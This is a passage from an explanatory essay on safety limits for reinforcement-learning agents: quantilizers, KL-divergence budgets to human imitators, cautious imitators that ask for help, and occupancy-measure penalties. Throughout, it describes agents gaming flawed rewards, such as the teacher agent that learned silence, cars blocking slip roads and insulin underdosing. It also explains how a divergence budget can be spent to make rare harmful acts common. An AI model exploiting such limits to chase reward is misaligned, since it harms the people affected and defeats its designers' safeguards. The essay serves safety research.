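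Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately poor reward. In one task, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Each quantilizer cloned only the demonstrations that scored best on the poor reward. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than an agent that cloned all the demonstrations in two tasks, and only the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than that agent in the hopping task.

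One of the two disappointing tasks was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee held. The small dataset may partly explain the disappointing result. The best 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with about 38 runs for the best 1% of the 3,835 hopping runs. A stricter quantilizer always has fewer examples to learn from. One participant in an online discussion at Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

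*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection, that optimising less strongly restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless. It doesn't expect the safety gained to be worth the lost performance. This objection seems right for a chess program, but a robot that gives out medicine only needs to be about as good as a competent nurse, so it has less to lose from weaker optimisation.

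### What a divergence budget allows

An anchor policy limits the agent less strictly than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become, while the KL divergence from an anchor policy is an average over everything the agent does. The agent can therefore stay close to human behaviour on average and still make one rare action far more likely.

We can calculate by how much. Suppose the agent's divergence from people, with the agent's distribution first, is at most $b$ nats. Let $p$ be the probability that people cause some event and $P$ the probability that the agent does. The divergence can't increase if we look only at whether the event happens, so

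$$P \ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p} \le b$$

The left side equals $P\ln(1/p)$, plus a second term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is at most $\ln 2$. Dropping the second term and rearranging gives

$$P \le \frac{b + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For an event that people cause one time in a million, $\ln(1/p)$ is 13.8. The table compares this simple bound with the exact limit from the first formula.

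| Budget in nats | Simple bound | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

With a budget of 13.8 nats, the agent can cause a one-in-a-million event every time. To keep the event's probability below one in 1,000, the designer would have to set a budget of about 0.006 nats, which would leave the agent little room to improve on people at anything.

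The third row shows how a limit on divergence alone differs from a quantilizer. At $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer's divergence from people is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and it causes the one-in-a-million event at most once in 10,000 times. An agent limited only to a divergence of 4.6 nats can cause the event 38% of the time, by using all of its allowed divergence to make that one act more likely.

These budgets also cover the agent's whole run. If a robot on a ward diverges from the nurses' behaviour by an average of 0.1 nats per decision and makes 100 decisions in a shift, it uses 10 nats. With a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the divergence depends on how much reward the agent can gain by diverging. At a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1, an action that people take one time in a million becomes more likely than not if it earns 14 points more than the alternatives.

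The budget doesn't rule out rare harm, but that doesn't mean an agent will cause it. The driving agents that stayed near their anchor lost reward whenever they crashed, so the reward gave them no incentive to make rare crashes more common. The danger comes from harms that carry no penalty in the task reward, or that increase it.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The calculation so far has compared the agent with people, but in practice the designer has only an imitator trained on records of what people did. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can be very close to a good imitator of a person without being close to that person.

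Their simplest example uses three coins. The first, which we trust, never lands heads. The second imitates it but lands heads one time in 1,000. With the trusted coin as the first argument, the divergence is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. The third coin copies the second exactly, so its divergence from the second is zero. But its divergence from the trusted coin, with the third coin as the first argument, is infinite, because the third coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. If the third coin were allowed to diverge from the second by 7 nats, it could land heads every time.

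The problem arises because training an imitator and limiting an agent use the divergence with its arguments in opposite orders. Behaviour cloning hardly penalises the imitator for giving a small probability to something people would never do, and the designer can't easily measure that error either. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations without the expert's policy are enough to calculate the divergence with the expert first, but not with the agent first.

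An ideal imitator would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues consider Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Programs lose weight when they predict the records badly. Their main theorem concerns an event that does not appear in the records, such as the first time smoke fills the ward.

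1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. The second program needs some extra code to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for good actions. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the second program starts with about one millionth of the first one's weight.
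3. The event isn't in the records, so both programs have made the same predictions. No amount of human data has changed the ratio between their weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of about one in a million to the possibility that people will now start pursuing reward at any cost.
5. An agent that does so pays at most $20 \ln 2$, or about 14 nats, for departing from the imitator. It pays this once, however long it goes on.

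The agent can also behave like people until the event happens and save its budget for afterwards. More demonstrations barely help, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Reaching the millionth dose, for example, takes only a few words to describe and cannot have happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

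Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. A designer could instead limit the total variation distance, which is the total amount of probability that the agent moves from one action to another. Moving 5% of the probability onto theft would then use the same amount of the limit whether people steal on one visit in 100 or never, whereas a KL limit forbids any action to which the imitator assigns zero probability. Under a total variation limit, the only actions the agent makes more common are those that earn the most reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

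### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that a nearly reward-maximising policy exists within a certain budget. This can be dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward is bad and the agent is capable enough to find the policy. Cohen and colleagues don't prove the first condition, but cite earlier work on agents that pursue an incomplete goal or interfere with how people reward them. Both conditions can hold even if the people whose behaviour the imitator learned from are completely trustworthy.

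The length of the extra code also matters. Twenty bits is shorter than three letters of ordinary computer text, and a program that plans ahead would surely need more. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, so the theorem is worrying at that budget only if the extra code is no longer than that. But an agent that departs from the imitator by 0.1 nats per decision uses 1,000 nats, or more than 1,400 bits, over 10,000 decisions. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that work for a long time under a penalty that looks small at each step.

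Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They suggest that if it goes wrong, better machine learning systems might go wrong in the same way. This is a reason for caution, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much probability a particular neural network gives to an act that no nurse would commit.

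### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, to test whether real imitators have a similar weakness. They trained an agent to play the teacher in conversations with a student. The unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's replies and also served as the anchor. After each reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received the rating as a reward between 0 and 1.

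The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word). Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

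The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns half a point. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget in the first few turns to establish silence. After that, staying silent used little of the budget, because Mixtral predicts that a conversation full of empty lines will continue that way. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more half points, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agents with that budget used almost all of it in the same way.

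Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated the 10-nat agents better than the original Mixtral model in only 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat agents better in 11.3%. The 20-nat agents beat the 10-nat agents only 17.7% of the time. By these ratings, the extra budget made the teacher worse.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologised for bothering them. If they are right, the agents departed further from real teachers than from the imitator, as in the coin example. But Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how often real teachers do this, so the comparison with people is an educated guess.

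Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same halved the average divergence per token. Silence remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A small average divergence per step therefore gives little reassurance in a long run. The researchers recommend that developers consider the total divergence.

The reward also made this strategy unusually easy to find. The agent could collect half a point for every empty reply, as often as the conversation allowed. This is an obvious loophole, and a designer who noticed it could give empty replies no points. Still, the experiment shows that a limit that looks tight can allow behaviour that hardly anyone would want. Because it doesn't include a comparison with an agent trained without a budget, we can't tell how much harm the budget prevented.

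Cohen and colleagues describe their results as support for parts of the theory, not a direct test of it. The agents redirected the imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. But the theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple whether or not it does. The abstract of their July 2025 version still describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

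### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so if even one hypothesis assigns some probability to a dangerous act, the imitator does too. A cautious imitator keeps all the hypotheses that are still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

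Suppose an unfamiliar alarm sounds on the ward, and two equally likely hypotheses predict what a nurse would do.

| Response to the alarm | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a doctor | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Carries on working | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.245 | 0.10 |
| Switches the alarm off | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Asks for help | – | – | – | 0.30 |

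An agent anchored to the ordinary imitator could switch the alarm off every time with a budget of $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, but no finite budget would allow this if the agent were anchored to the cautious imitator.

The guarantee holds because the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the nurse does, provided one of the hypotheses it keeps describes her correctly. An agent's divergence from the nurse is therefore no larger than its divergence from the cautious imitator, so an agent kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the nurse. Such an agent can't do anything the nurse would never do.

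The designer has to set a very low threshold for discarding hypotheses to make it likely that the imitator keeps the correct one. Suppose the correct hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, and the designer wants to be 99% sure of keeping it. The imitator may then discard a hypothesis only if its weight is less than about one hundred-millionth of the total weight of all hypotheses ranked at least as high. With so many hypotheses left, some will usually disagree, so the imitator asks the human often, especially early on.

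The questions do become rarer. An earlier proof shows that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step, added up over all steps, have a finite total. But the decline could still be slow, with the probability falling only slightly faster than one divided by the cube root of the number of steps, which is about 10% at the thousandth step and 1% at the millionth. A hospital would need someone available to answer throughout that time.

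When the paper appeared, nobody could build this imitator, because the full method considers every possible program and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to approximate it. A designer could train several neural networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The networks might all miss the same possibility, particularly if they learned from the same records. Cohen and colleagues also warn that any limit designed to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may prevent some superhuman performance.

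Even a perfect cautious imitator would restore only the protection that comes from staying close to human behaviour. If nurses give a dangerous dose one time in a million, an agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from their behaviour could still give it about 76% of the time. On a ward where everyone skips the second check, all the imitator's hypotheses would predict that nurses skip it, so the imitator would have no reason to ask.

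### Comparing the situations an agent reaches

Each of the silent teacher's later actions looked normal given the silence before it. In a forum reply to Cohen and colleagues, a commenter suggested checking whether an agent's output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "The teacher ignores the student" would probably stand out. The commenter noted that someone would have to test this.

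*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops a related idea for agents in general. It compares the agent with a base policy using their occupancy measures, which describe how often each one reaches each situation and takes each action there, with earlier steps counted more heavily. In the paper's example, a program gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the written reward overemphasises the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks almost the same at each decision, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, where the base policy seldom lets it go.

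Small differences between the agent and the human model can add up to behaviour that would be very unlikely under the model. Suppose a doctor chooses the lower of two doses half the time, and the agent chooses it 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision, but after 1,000 decisions the agent has given the lower dose about 600 times. Someone choosing each dose at random with equal probability would give it at least that many times less than once in a billion runs of 1,000 decisions.

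Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the base policy. This penalises rare situations much more heavily. If an agent spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends a millionth of its time, and otherwise matches it, the KL divergence is about 6 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000.

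Their theorem gives a lower limit on how much the agent improves on the base policy according to the true reward, meaning what the designer really wants. Let $r$ be the correlation between the written and the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. If each improvement is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{written improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

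Suppose the correlation between the written and true rewards is 0.8. If the written reward improves by 0.4 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the written reward improves by 1 but the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem applies only if the agent avoids every situation that the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that limiting how far the agent's actions differ from the base policy's generally can't provide such a guarantee.

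The method was tested on five tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, for example, a few automated cars earn reward for raising the average speed. Without any limit, the cars learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway so that traffic already on it moved freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
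|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, a limit on actions kept the agent from doing much worse than the base policy but didn't let it do any better. Comparing situations as well as actions brought it close to an agent trained on the true reward. Most of that gain came from comparing situations, since a chi-squared limit on actions alone scored −74.8. In the traffic task, however, comparing situations without actions scored −2.18 with the chi-squared divergence, worse than either limit on actions.

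These scores are for the strength of limit at which Laidlaw and colleagues found each method earned the most true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The designer could use the theorem to calculate a recommended strength, but would first have to estimate the correlation with the true reward. The new method makes the choice easier because it worked well over a wider range of strengths than limits on actions did.

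The fifth task was training a chatbot from human preferences. The two kinds of limit are equivalent here because the whole answer counts as one action and the chatbot has no influence over which question it receives. The chi-squared limit scored 16.94, slightly better than the usual KL limit at 16.81, and the base policy scored 16.37. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ for chatbots that hold long conversations or use tools, because their earlier actions affect what they face later.

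Comparing situations also takes more work. The researchers couldn't calculate the divergence directly, so they trained a second neural network to distinguish situations the agent reaches from those the base policy reaches, and updated it as the agent learned. This requires running both policies many times, which is possible with a simulated patient but not with real ones. The agent might also find dangerous situations that the second network wrongly classifies as ordinary.

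### Caution in the reward

A designer can build caution into the reward instead of the anchor. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for language models trained on human preferences, by adjusting the learned reward so that it tends to underestimate. A KL penalty made the model much better when it was trained on an ordinary learned reward, but with the pessimistic reward the model did better without the penalty. If this holds more widely, some of the need for an anchor comes from rewards that overestimate the value of unfamiliar behaviour.

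*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses limiting how far ahead an agent plans by ignoring any outcome beyond a set horizon during training. A person's approval can replace the later rewards. The paper cites an experiment in which this prevented language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps. Limiting the horizon might also have discouraged the silent teacher from using up its budget early to earn half points later. But the agent learns nothing from outcomes after the horizon, such as an infection that appears two days after a treatment.

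*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to the problem of unprecedented events. The true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that a step could bring a large loss. Once it has received high rewards for a long time, it has a lot to lose from trying something new. Suppose its usual conduct earns 0.9 per step, and a new scheme would earn 1 but seems to have a 1% chance of losing 100. The scheme is worth about −0.01 on average, so the agent keeps to its usual conduct. If the value it expects falls below a threshold, it hands control to a safe mentor.

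Ebtekar and Cohen prove that such an agent can still learn to perform well while consulting the mentor less and less often. Like the cautious imitator, it relies on a mentor who is safe to follow when the unexpected happens. But a nurse who has never seen smoke on the ward may not know what to do when the robot asks her.
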